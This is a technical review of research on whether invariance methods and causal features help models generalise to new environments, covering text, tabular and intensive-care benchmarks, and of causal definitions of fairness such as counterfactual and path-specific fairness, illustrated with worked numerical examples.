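These gains are less impressive than they look. All three tasks have only two classes, and on Colored MNIST a model that gave every image the same label would score about 50%. TCRI scored 53.0%, which is barely better, and reached only 55% and 60% in the two easier environments. On the PACS photographs, it scored 65.0% while ERM scored 97.6%. The table also shows the better of two versions of the method for each dataset, and on the altered PACS the other version's worst score was 35.1%. Salaudeen and Koyejo acknowledge that TCRI is very conservative and recommend it only where new environments may differ greatly from the old ones.

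Part of TCRI's advantage comes from its selection rule. When Salaudeen and Koyejo chose every method's settings using data from the test environment, IRM's accuracy in the reversed Colored MNIST environment rose from 10.0% to 51.0%, and ERM's rose to 26.5%. So IRM could produce a model about as accurate as TCRI's in that environment, but accuracy in the training environments was not enough to identify it.

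Researchers have reported gains on the standard benchmarks with other causal methods. In *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also separate causal features from environment-specific ones, using a network that splits early into two branches. They report that it compares well with the leading methods on DomainBed. However, the method also randomly alters the style of the training images, which can remove spurious features by itself, so the result does not isolate the effect of separating causal features.

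### Shortcuts in text

The strongest recent results for IRM come from text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) asked whether it matters how a shortcut arises. They used three text datasets, where the tasks were to predict whether an Amazon book review is helpful, what topic an AG News article covers, and whether an IMDB film description is for a thriller or a romance. In each dataset they created three kinds of shortcut. In the first, the label determines a token that they inserted throughout the text. In the second, a hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted feature. In the third, they selected examples so that the label and an existing feature tended to occur together.

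Every shortcut was stronger in one training environment than in the other. For example, the inserted token agreed with the label 70% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. In the test environment, the shortcut always indicated the wrong label. Both methods used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, with its weights frozen, and trained only a linear classifier on top. The table gives accuracy in the test environment, with ERM first and IRM second.

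| Origin of the shortcut | Amazon reviews | AG News | IMDB genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| A hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection of examples | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine comparisons, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data. IRM often started to discard the shortcut even when its strength differed only slightly between environments, though larger differences generally helped more.

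Grunenwald and colleagues then tested a shortcut that already existed in the data: the correlation between gender and profession in Bias in Bios, a collection of 397,000 short biographies. They paired professions, such as physician and nurse, and resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never in the test data. Over ten pairs, average accuracy rose from 43% with ERM to 79% with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, the hardest pair, it rose from 8% to 47%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

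Tuning was again a problem in a third experiment, which used film reviews with inserted actors' names. IRM with λ = 10 was slightly more accurate than ERM in the test environment, at 74.5% compared with 73.9%. With λ = 100 it relied much less on the names, but its accuracy fell to 70.4%. The better setting depends on whether a user cares more about accuracy or about making the model ignore names.

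These tests are close to ideal conditions for IRM. The researchers knew what the shortcut was, built environments in which its strength varied, and reversed it completely at test time. In several tests they also added errors to the labels, which weakens the real signal relative to the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues cite Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), who found the same pattern earlier. On a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when the researchers made the environments differ in a known bias.

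IRM did much less well in another recent test on text. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied datasets that combine several sources, where the link between source and label later changes. For example, a hospital that supplied mostly notes about drug abuse might start to send a random sample of its notes. A model that has learned to recognise the hospital's writing style will then overestimate how many of its notes are about drug abuse.

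Tan and colleagues arranged the training data so that about 20% of the texts from one source had a positive label and about 80% of those from the other, then swapped the two figures for the test. They used three datasets: clinical notes about drug abuse, hospital notes for predicting death, and hate speech. For each method they tried 16 random combinations of settings, kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, and trained five times with it. The average accuracy in the worst-performing group after the shift was:

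| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 57% |
| IRM | 59% |
| ERM with repeated examples (upsampling) | 64% |
| ERM with discarded examples (downsampling) | 65% |

The last two methods balance the training data so that the source no longer predicts the label. Like IRM, they need to know where each text came from. IRM's two-point lead over ERM is within the variation between runs. Tan and colleagues also tested fourteen other methods, and none matched simple balancing on average.

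Accuracy on the line does not explain this result, because performance before the shift poorly predicted performance after it among repeated runs of ERM, and the shift reversed a correlation on which the models relied. A more likely explanation is that the share of positive labels differed between sources. When the label produces the text and positive labels are four times as common in one source as in the other, even features that reflect only the label fail IRM's test for invariance. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the classes balanced in every environment and state that IRM's success on their anti-causal task depends on this. For their problem, Tan and colleagues instead derive the requirement that predictions be independent of the source among texts with the same label.

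### Does large-scale pretraining change the comparison?

Pretraining on huge collections of images or text might give a model features good enough that ordinary training needs no help from invariance methods. It might also expose the model to data like that in the supposedly new environment. Even in DomainBed, the networks for natural images were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On PACS, ERM's accuracy was 97.8% when the test environment was photographs, compared with 78.0% for cartoons and 79.1% for sketches. Pretraining on photographs probably helped, though photographs may also just be easier to classify.

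*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) treats this as a leak of information about the test environment. It recommends starting from networks pretrained on unlabelled images and testing each trained model in several environments instead of one. The problem is worse for newer models trained on image collections from the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that these collections cover so many styles that they may include those used for testing, in which case a high score does not show whether the model can handle an unfamiliar environment.

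Pretraining also makes it harder to say what counts as a spurious correlation. The usual tests train a model on deliberately skewed data, whereas a large vision-language model learns from a broad mixture of data with no single label to predict. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) therefore looks for cases where such models rely too heavily on a correlation that usually, but not always, holds. The paper measures a weakness of pretrained models and does not compare training methods.

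The best evidence on IRM with a pretrained model comes from Grunenwald and colleagues, who froze a small model and trained a linear classifier on its outputs. With only 768 weights per output, the classifier could not easily avoid the IRM penalty by memorising the training data, as a fully fine-tuned large model might. They leave fully fine-tuned models and naturally occurring environments to future work. A convincing test would require fine-tuning the same large model with IRM, with ERM and with balanced data, choosing all settings without test data, and using a test environment known to be absent from the pretraining data.

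## Do models restricted to causal features do better in new populations?

When IRM fails on images or text, it is hard to tell whether relying on causes was a bad idea or the method did not find them. This is easier to tell with tables of data about people, because each column has a known meaning, such as age or occupation, and researchers can pick out the likely causes by hand. Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this for 16 prediction tasks in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*. In all 16, models that used every available feature had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both the training environments and a new one.

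### The tasks

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). TableShift has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as health, finance, education and voting, each with a shift between real populations. In one task, models learn to predict high incomes in eight regions of the United States and are then tested on data from New England. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which well-tuned ordinary models had a statistically significant shift gap, meaning a difference in accuracy between the training environment and the new one.

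In a comparison of 19 methods, including IRM and REx, none consistently beat the ordinary models. As on many image benchmarks, models that were more accurate in the training environments tended to be more accurate in the new one (correlation 0.81). Accuracy in the training environments and the change in the base rate together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy after the shift.

A change in the base rate can change a model's accuracy even if everything the model has learned remains true. Nastl and Hardt report how much accuracy a model that always gave the more common answer would lose in a new population. The table compares this loss, in percentage points, with that of the best tree-based model that Gardner and colleagues tuned.

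| Task | Always the more common answer | Tuned tree model |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Sepsis | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Public health insurance | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| High income | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Answers in an online learning tool | 13.2 | 34.5 |

In the first three tasks, a model that has learned nothing loses about as much accuracy as a good one, so the shift gaps are weak evidence about whether the relationships between features and outcome held in the new population. The last two tasks are more informative. The income model performed well despite a large change in the base rate, while the model of students' answers lost far more accuracy than the change in the base rate would suggest.

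### Sorting the features

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of each task using published research, and consulted a doctor for the intensive-care data. In the diabetes task, models learn from white respondents to an American health survey and then predict diabetes among respondents of other races. Its 25 features fall into four groups:

| Group | Rule | Features in the diabetes task |
|---|---|---|
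| Causal | Almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, ever having smoked 100 cigarettes, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal | May affect the outcome, or affects it but may also be affected by it | Body mass index, income, diet, alcohol, exercise, current smoking, mental health and others |
| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke, health insurance, time since last cholesterol test |
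| Other | No plausible direct effect on the outcome | State, year of the survey |

Obesity, for instance, raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain, so body mass index counts as only arguably causal. Nastl and Hardt trained their "arguably causal" models on both the causal and the arguably causal features, 17 in total for this task.

The strict causal sets are small. In two tasks based on intensive-care records, they contain 5 of 7,491 features, including age, sex and ethnicity. Restricting a model to such a set discards much of the information and, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge, may leave out real causes. The arguably causal set is meant to include any omitted causes, since it should ideally contain every cause in the data.

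For each task and feature set, they trained 12 types of model, or 23 in the eight tasks with several usable training environments, and tried 50 combinations of settings for each type. They chose the settings by validation accuracy in the training environments, so no data from the new environment influenced the choice. They trained 42,000 models for the main results and another 468,000 for robustness checks and other experiments.

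### What the models did

In all 16 tasks, models using all the features had the best accuracy, and models using the arguably causal features did at least as well as those using only the strictly causal ones, again within error bars. In 7 tasks, the models with only causal features had learned little more than to predict the majority label.

This is partly a result of measuring accuracy. About 13% of respondents in the diabetes training data have the disease. Even if a feature doubles somebody's risk to 26%, "no diabetes" is still the best guess, so a model with a few weak features will predict that for everyone. Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome. But both measures are based on yes-or-no predictions, and a model can be poor at those and still produce useful risk scores.

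Models with all the features had a significantly smaller drop in accuracy after the shift than causal models in 7 tasks. The causal models had a smaller drop, which might justify accepting their lower accuracy, in only one task. This was the prediction of deaths in hospital, where their drop was smaller because they predicted that every patient would survive.

Five tasks had anti-causal features, which the theory treats as especially risky. On their own, these features did no better in the training environments than always predicting the most common label, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. There is a fairly simple explanation for this result, though Nastl and Hardt call it astounding. High blood pressure alone may not make diabetes more likely than not, but it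 can do so in a patient with other risk factors. It may also stand in for a cause that is missing from the data. The diabetes task has no column for age, a major risk factor for the most common form of the disease, and people with high blood pressure or heart disease tend to be older.

Features with no plausible causal role also helped. Removing marital status or employer-provided health insurance worsened predictions of income in New England, and removing opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control worsened predictions of who votes in the South. Nastl and Hardt suggest that such features reveal a person's economic position or social group, and that these groups may look similar across regions.

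IRM, REx and three related methods were trained on all the features without being told which were stable. In the eight tasks where they could run, none did better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Their accuracy was usually between that of models trained on the causal features and that of models trained on the arguably causal ones. They may have learned representations similar to the hand-picked features, or they may just have predicted poorly. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the standard models included tree ensembles, which often do better than neural networks on tabular data, whereas IRM requires a model trained by gradient descent.

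### Letting algorithms choose the causes

Causal discovery algorithms, which try to infer causes from the data, did not help either. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) looks for sets of features that have the same relationship to the outcome in every training environment, then keeps the features common to all of those sets. It could run on six tasks. In four of them it found no such set, and in a fifth it identified no causes. The PC algorithm, which infers a graph from tests of conditional independence, returned causes in 4 of 14 tasks. FCI, a relative of PC that allows for hidden variables, returned them in only one of the 14.

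Many of the causes the algorithms identified were implausible. PC and FCI both identified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes. ICP selected two causes of unemployment, which were whether people had worked in the previous week and their relationship to the head of their household. Another algorithm selected being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment, though it needed so much memory that Nastl and Hardt ran it on data from only 1,000 people. No feature set selected by ICP, PC or FCI did better than the arguably causal features.

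ICP's rejections on the income task suggest that exact invariance, which the theory assumes, did not hold for any set of recorded features, unless the test's statistical model fitted badly. They do not prove that the relationships differed by much, because the test had data on about 121,000 people, enough to detect very small differences between regions.

### One exception

Sorting features by hand is error-prone, so Nastl and Hardt checked whether a few mistakes could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal sets, and tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. ASSISTments was the only task in which any subset clearly beat the full set in the new environment.

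In this task, models predict whether a student will answer a question correctly at the first attempt in an online learning tool. They are trained on data from about 700 schools and tested on 10 others. Every subset of features that beat the full set left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. Removing that feature improved accuracy in the new schools, even though it is one of the clearest causal features in the whole study.

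Nastl and Hardt don't explain this, but they note that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the new ones. The models may have learned how hard each skill was for students in the training schools and had too little data on the skills common in the new ones. Relying on a causal relationship doesn't make a model robust if it had too little data to learn that relationship. The exception therefore supports the idea that dropping an unstable feature can help, but not that the features to keep are the causal ones.

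### Why might all the features be best?

Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the worst-case guarantee for causal predictors, but they argue that its assumptions, such as a complete set of causes and an unchanging mechanism, are unlikely to hold in data like these. Social scientists seldom expect a causal effect to be the same everywhere. For example, smaller classes may have improved teaching results in Tennessee, but they did much less in California. Each task also has only one new environment, which may not resemble the worst case. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features did better only when the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal features.

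They also offer a simple argument for using all the features. If each environment is a positive reweighting of the others, they say, the classifier that is optimal in one is optimal in all. Standard models often come close to the optimum on tabular data with a moderate number of features, so it makes sense to fit the best model we can.

This argument needs a condition that Nastl and Hardt do not spell out. Suppose the new distribution Q comes from the old one P by giving each combination of features x and label y a weight w(x, y). Then

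Q(y | x) is proportional to w(x, y)·P(y | x).

A weight that depends only on x cancels and leaves the best prediction unchanged, but one that also depends on y can change it. For somebody with a 40% chance of a positive label, doubling the weight of positive cases raises the chance to 57%, which changes the best guess from negative to positive. Colored MNIST is a counterexample to the unqualified claim, because its environments are positive reweightings of each other. The argument is sound when the features almost determine the label or when the environments differ only in what kinds of people they contain, and whether a given task meets either condition is an empirical question.

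Nastl and Hardt conclude that supporters of causal methods bear the burden of proof and should provide real datasets on which the methods succeed. They suggest two possible sources. The first is predicting death from pneumonia. Hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment made them less likely to die than other patients, so a model trained on hospital records would wrongly classify them as safe to treat at home. The second is a hospital that changed its record system in 2008. Models trained on the raw measurements became much less accurate, but models that used broader clinical concepts defined by experts lost little accuracy.

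### The reply

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) argues that Nastl and Hardt's results do not contradict causal theory, because the features they labelled causal do not behave as true causes should. The paper examines the income, public health insurance and voting tasks, in which causal features did especially badly. It uses Nastl and Hardt's own measurements of concept shift, which is a change in the relationship between a feature and the outcome. Many of the features labelled causal or arguably causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, had the largest shifts, while many non-causal features barely shifted.

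Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or there are unmeasured confounders, hidden variables that affect both a feature and the outcome. Hidden variables are likely, as the missing age column in the diabetes task suggests, but the evidence allows other explanations. The measurements cover one feature at a time, whereas in theory stability is guaranteed only given all the causes together. Suppose income depends on age and education in the same way everywhere, but people in New England are better educated. The relationship between age alone and income will then be different there, even though the mechanism is the same. The mechanism itself may also differ between regions. If race affects income through discrimination, we should expect its effect to vary from place to place.

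They illustrate their argument with simulated data from the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature and r is a set of non-causal ones. In training, s = 1. If s is still 1 in the test data, a regression on all the features wins. If s = −1, the non-causal relationship has changed sign, and the regression on x alone wins.

The equation also shows how large a change this takes. Let V be the variance of b·r, and suppose that x and r are independent with mean zero and that the noise has variance 1. With enough training data, the expected squared errors are

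1 + s²V for the causal feature alone, and 1 + (1 − s)²V for all the features.

The causal model wins only when s is below one half. A non-causal relationship that loses 40% of its strength is still worth using.

The simulation's result is consistent with Nastl and Hardt's findings, since their own simulations also showed that causal features can do better under a strong enough shift of the right kind. The reply rebuts a stronger conclusion that readers might draw from their study, that a model using the complete set of true causes would generalise badly. The study could not test this, because nobody knows whether any of its 16 tables contains all the true causes.

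In their reply, Machlanski and colleagues concede most of the practical points. They accept that non-causal relationships can be stable across the environments in a study, that dropping features that are effects of an illness discards useful information, and that causal features may not be the better choice when the shift is small. They also say that the lessons of causality cannot be reduced to rules for selecting features. They explain the results by arguing that the theory's assumptions do not hold in these data, which is close to Nastl and Hardt's own explanation.

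### Later evidence

In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) accept that ordinary training often beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. They give two reasons: the training environments usually do not reveal which features are invariant, and even when they do, those features may predict poorly in the population of interest.

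Their main example is a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. Each variable has its own noise with variance 1. In the new population, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t, while the other symptom keeps the same relationship to the disease. The table gives the mean squared error of four models trained on the old population. The column for a single cause follows from their equations.

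| Shift t | All features | Both causes | Both causes and the stable symptom | One cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.5 | 11 |

The model with all the features does best until the shift reaches about 1.2, and it does better than the model with only the two causes until about 2.4. The causal model with one cause missing does worse than the model with all the features at every size of shift, because it cannot adjust for changes in the missing cause. The same thing may well have happened in the 16 tasks, where the strictly causal sets were probably incomplete. If only one of the causes differed between the training environments, ICP would return only that cause and have the same problem.

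Kostin and colleagues propose using a few labelled examples from the new population to choose between such models. The number required is inversely proportional to the difference in error between the models, and they prove that no method can reliably work with substantially fewer. In simulations of the skin cancer example, four labelled cases were enough to reject the bad models after a large shift, but not after a moderate one. Causal knowledge helps by shortening the list of candidates, but it was not always available. When they tried to predict the activity of one gene from that of others, ICP accepted no set of features.

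The closest thing to a counterexample is *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025), which used data on 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. Anchor regression penalises differences in average error between environments. It reduced the squared error in predictions of a marker of kidney function by about 1% to 3% for several of the hospitals or databases left out of training. A version based on decision trees gave similar gains. The largest reduction, about 3%, was for a Chinese children's hospital, whose data differed most from the training data.

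These gains are small but not trivial. For some databases, a model trained only on local patients would have needed about twice as many patients to match anchor regression as to match the version without the penalty. But the method keeps the treatments, laboratory results and vital signs that other researchers had found useful for prediction, rather than restricting the model to causal features.

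The size of the gain also depends on the strength of the penalty. Londschien and colleagues chose the strength by leaving out one training database at a time. The resulting value usually suited hospitals similar to those in the training data but was too low for the most unusual ones, where the penalty could help most.

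## How do causal definitions of fairness work?

Causal knowledge can help us choose a model's inputs, and it can also help us ask what the model would have predicted for somebody if their protected attribute had been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues based counterfactual fairness on this question in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). Leaving the attribute out of the inputs does not guarantee this kind of fairness, because the attribute may already have affected the other inputs.

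### Computing a counterfactual

Let A be the protected attribute, X the other observed features and Ŷ the prediction. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. The subscript A←a′ means that we set the attribute to a′ and let the change work its way through the causal model. Both sides describe the same person, so the criterion compares people with their own counterfactuals and not with members of another group.

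Suppose a university scores applicants on an entrance test T and the number of advanced courses C they took at school. Applicants with A = 1 come from a group with less access to test coaching and advanced courses:

T = 60 − 10A + U_T
C = 5 − 2A + U_C
Score = T + 5C

The noise terms U_T and U_C stand for everything else that affects the two results, such as ability and effort. They have mean zero and do not depend on A. Take an applicant from group 1 with a test score of 58 and four advanced courses. Computing the counterfactual takes three steps:

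1. Infer the noise ("abduction"). The group averages are 50 and 3, so U_T = 8 and U_C = 1.
2. Change the attribute ("action"). Set A to 0.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it ("prediction"). The test score becomes 68 and the number of courses becomes 6.

The applicant's score is 78, but it would have been 98 in the other group, so the university's formula is not counterfactually fair, even though it never uses A. Adding 20 points to the score of everyone in group 1 would make the formula counterfactually fair. It would also raise that group's average from 65 to 85, matching the other group's, so the corrected score would satisfy independence (demographic parity) on average. Kusner and colleagues proved that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies independence whenever it depends only on noise that is independent of A and can be recovered exactly from the observed data.

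The correction uses the protected attribute. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars but are no more likely to have accidents. In a linear version, let X = A + U be the preference for red and Y = U the accident rate, where A is group membership (0 or 1, with groups of equal size) and U is aggressiveness, with variance 1. A regression on X alone predicts 0.8X, so it overcharges one group by 0.8 on average relative to the other. A regression on both X and A predicts X − A, which equals U and is fair. If A also affected accidents, the ordinary regression on both would no longer be counterfactually fair.

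The simplest way to achieve counterfactual fairness is to use only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. There may be few of these in data about people, so Kusner and colleagues also use inferred noise. They tried this on data about 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance test scores. The root mean squared error was 0.873 for a model with all the features, 0.894 for one without race and sex, and 0.918 and 0.929 for two counterfactually fair models. The fair models' errors were 5% to 6% higher than the full model's. However, Kusner and colleagues believe that first-year grades are biased, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from predicting that bias. Their test of fairness assumed that their own causal model was true.

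### Allowing some paths and blocking others

Counterfactual fairness removes all effects of the protected attribute, even those that may be fair. At Berkeley in the 1970s, women applied more often to departments that rejected more applicants. In the data that Chiappa and Gillam (2018) use in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, the university admitted 45.5% of male applicants and 30.4% of female ones, and department choice accounts for the whole difference. Chiappa and Gillam do not consider it unfair for sex to affect admission through department choice. Their definition requires a prediction to stay the same when the attribute changes only along the paths that somebody has judged unfair.

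In the university example, suppose the admissions committee thinks the effect of coaching on test scores is unfair, but that advanced courses reflect real preparation. It would then correct the test score and leave the number of courses unchanged. The table compares the applicant from group 1 with one from group 0 who scored 65 and took five courses.

| Applicant | No correction | Only the test path blocked | Both paths blocked |
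|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (test 58, 4 courses) | 78 | 88 | 98 |
| Group 0 (test 65, 5 courses) | 90 | 90 | 90 |

If there is one place left, the applicant from group 1 gets it only if the committee blocks both paths.

Chiappa and Gillam's method works the same way, but uses neural networks instead of linear equations. It infers each person's noise, recomputes the variables on the unfair paths as though the person belonged to a baseline group, and carries the correction through to any later variables. This keeps information about the individual that earlier methods averaged away. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, an earlier method was 72% accurate. Chiappa and Gillam's was about 80% accurate at intermediate stages of training, compared with 83% without the correction. However, the method needs a penalty to keep the inferred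 noise independent of sex, and after longer training with this penalty its accuracy fell to 74%, no better than a trivial classifier's.

### Turning a fairness problem into a shift problem

A counterfactual changes one part of a causal model and keeps the rest, as a shift between environments often does. We can therefore treat a world without the unfair paths as a new environment and look for a model that performs well there. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* takes this approach, with an expert marking the unfair paths. The dataset without those paths may be only hypothetical.

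The primer applies the idea to medical images by dividing each image into features that the disease causes and features that reveal the patient's group. A dataset is unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction of the label once we know the disease features. Bias can enter in three ways. The disease may look different across groups, for example because some regions refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage. It may be more common in one group because of poorer access to healthcare. Or the labels may be less accurate for one group, as when a language model extracts diagnoses from reports in several languages and performs badly in some.

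These cases call for different responses. If the labels are wrong, a model that does well on the hypothetical dataset is also more accurate for today's patients. If poor access to healthcare really has made a disease more common in one group, the hypothetical dataset describes healthier people than those who will come to the clinic, so a model built for it could underestimate these patients' risk.

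The primer also proves that removing group information from a model's internal representation cannot be both effective and harmless if the test data follow the same distribution as the training data. If the information helped in training, it would help in testing too. Developers who remove it are therefore assuming that the two distributions differ.

Experiments suggest that such methods can help under a suitable shift. The researchers introduced bias into the training data and tested the models on unbiased data. Removing group information improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group when group membership was easy to detect from the images, as it is in chest X-rays. When membership was hard to detect, removing this information made predictions worse for everyone. The researchers had unbiased data to test on because they had created the bias themselves, but a hospital usually has no such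 dataset.

A correction for unfairness can also become outdated. If the government in the university example paid for coaching and closed the gap in test scores, adding 10 points to the scores of group 1 would overrate its members.

### Which group criterion corresponds to counterfactual fairness?

Counterfactual fairness concerns what would have happened to the same person in a different group, which nobody can observe, although anyone with the right data can check a group criterion. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) showed that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group criterion under certain conditions, and that which criterion depends on how the protected attribute became linked to the label. They also asked whether the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor on the biased data is the best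 possible predictor on unbiased data.

| Source of the link | Example | Matching criterion | Best on unbiased data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the label | Police record more of the crimes that one group commits | Independence | No general guarantee |
| Selection that depends on the label | Ill people and richer people are more likely to have a laboratory test | Separation | Yes, if the overall base rate is the same |
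| Selection that depends on the features | A bank's customers differ in finances and in group | Sufficiency | Yes |

A small calculation shows how selection on the label works. Two groups each contain 500 ill and 500 healthy people. A symptom occurs in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, so 80% of people with the symptom are ill. A clinic's records omit half of the ill people in group 0 and half of the healthy people in group 1.

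In these records, 67% of people with the symptom in group 0 are ill, compared with 89% in group 1. A model that uses group membership will learn these two figures, which are both wrong for the whole population. A model that uses only the symptom will learn the pooled figure, 600 out of 750, or 80%, which is correct. This second model is also counterfactually fair, because group membership does not affect the symptom.

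No such result holds for errors in the label, because the best predictor of recorded crime may not be the best predictor of actual crime.

The theory assumes that the link between attribute and label is "purely spurious". This means that neither affects the other and that, once we know someone's group, only features the attribute does not affect can carry information about the label. The assumption excludes many of the hardest cases, such as discrimination that reduces people's ability to repay a loan.

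The equivalence also relies on faithfulness, the assumption that causal effects do not cancel each other out. Suppose a university admits 30% of men on merit and 30% of women by lottery. This policy satisfies independence but treats individual women differently from how it would have treated them as men. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a university satisfies independence by admitting only the women who had faced the fewest barriers. Training a model to satisfy a group criterion may produce such cancellation. Passing the group test is therefore weaker evidence of counterfactual fairness than the theorem might suggest.

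Anthis and Veitch tested their theory on the Adult data with a simulated protected attribute and three kinds of simulated bias. When trained on data with label errors, the counterfactually fair model was 82.0% accurate on unbiased data, compared with 80.3% for an ordinary model. The figures were 86.6% and 85.7% with selection on the label, and 87.0% for both models with selection on the features. The gains were small, and the simulated biases were kinds the theory covers.

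*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) combines fairness and robustness in one training objective. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst average loss over all distributions within a chosen distance of the training data. The paper uses a distance that is zero between a person and their counterfactual in another group.

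In one example, education equals gender plus noise, and income equals gender plus twice education plus noise, with gender coded as 1 for men and 0 for women. A man with education 1 and income 1, in arbitrary units, would have had education 0 and income −2 if he had been a woman. The differences sum to 4, so by an ordinary distance measure the two would count as very different people.

For linear causal models and certain losses, the worst-case loss has two parts. The first is the model's highest loss on each person or any of their counterfactuals, with the label unchanged, averaged over people. The second is a penalty for sensitivity to small changes in features other than the protected attribute. On the Adult and COMPAS datasets, the method gave opposite decisions to people it counted as similar less often than ordinary training did, but it was slightly less accurate. It allows only small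 changes in the unprotected features, and assumes additive noise and no hidden common causes.

### Can sex or race be a cause?

Some statisticians accept only causes that somebody could in principle manipulate, and nobody can assign people a different race. It is also unclear what changing a person's race would involve. Anthis and Veitch imagine a black defendant called Bob and ask what it would mean for him to have been white. They ask whether his parents or grandparents would also have been white, and whether he would have grown up in the same neighbourhood. The answers affect his counterfactual record, but Anthis and Veitch do not try to settle these questions.

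Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a deeper objection. A causal diagram with an arrow from sex to department choice treats sex as a separate trait, whose meaning would stay the same if the arrow changed. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If women's typical subjects and careers help define what it means to be a woman in a society, we cannot change either sex or its relationship to those subjects and careers while holding the other fixed. They propose diagrams that show what makes up a social group instead of what it causes.

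Kusner and colleagues reply that a change of race is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. Researchers can also change how others perceive somebody's race, for example by altering the name on a job application. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues also mention this option in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022).

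Changing the name on an application is a good way to test whether its reader discriminates directly, but it cannot show how years of unequal schooling affected a test score. For that effect, asking about a specific change is clearer, such as what the applicant would have scored with the coaching that the other group typically receives. This avoids imagining the applicant as a different race or sex, though it probably would not satisfy Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who think discrimination is distinctively wrong because of the social meaning of a group.

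### Can data identify a counterfactual?

Even if the causal graph is correct, data cannot fully determine what would have happened to an individual. Suppose the noise in the university's test scores is symmetric around zero. The applicant who scored 58 was 8 points above the average for group 1. The equation above implies that she would also have been 8 points above average in group 0, scoring 68. But a different equation could reverse the sign of the noise in group 0, giving her a score of 52. Both equations imply the same distribution of scores in each group, so even an experiment that could assign people to groups would not distinguish them.

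We reject the second equation as implausible because of what we believe about tests, not because of the data. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and describe such models as provisional conjectures.

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) repeat a fairness audit with many plausible causal graphs and report how much the result varies. This helps when the graph's arrows are uncertain, but they compute only one counterfactual from each fitted model, so the results do not reflect uncertainty about the equations. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) draws new noise for the counterfactual instead of keeping the person's own. Under its causal model, counterfactual fairness then requires only independence among people with the same value of an underlying trait. We can check this from data only if we can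 recover the trait.

Counterfactual fairness can become extremely strict when it allows for uncertainty about individual counterfactuals. Nilforoshan and colleagues studied a hypothetical college that sees only applicants' race and test scores. Race affects scores through educational opportunities, and an applicant with any given score might have had any other score if their race had been different. They proved that this college is counterfactually fair only if it admits every applicant with the same probability.

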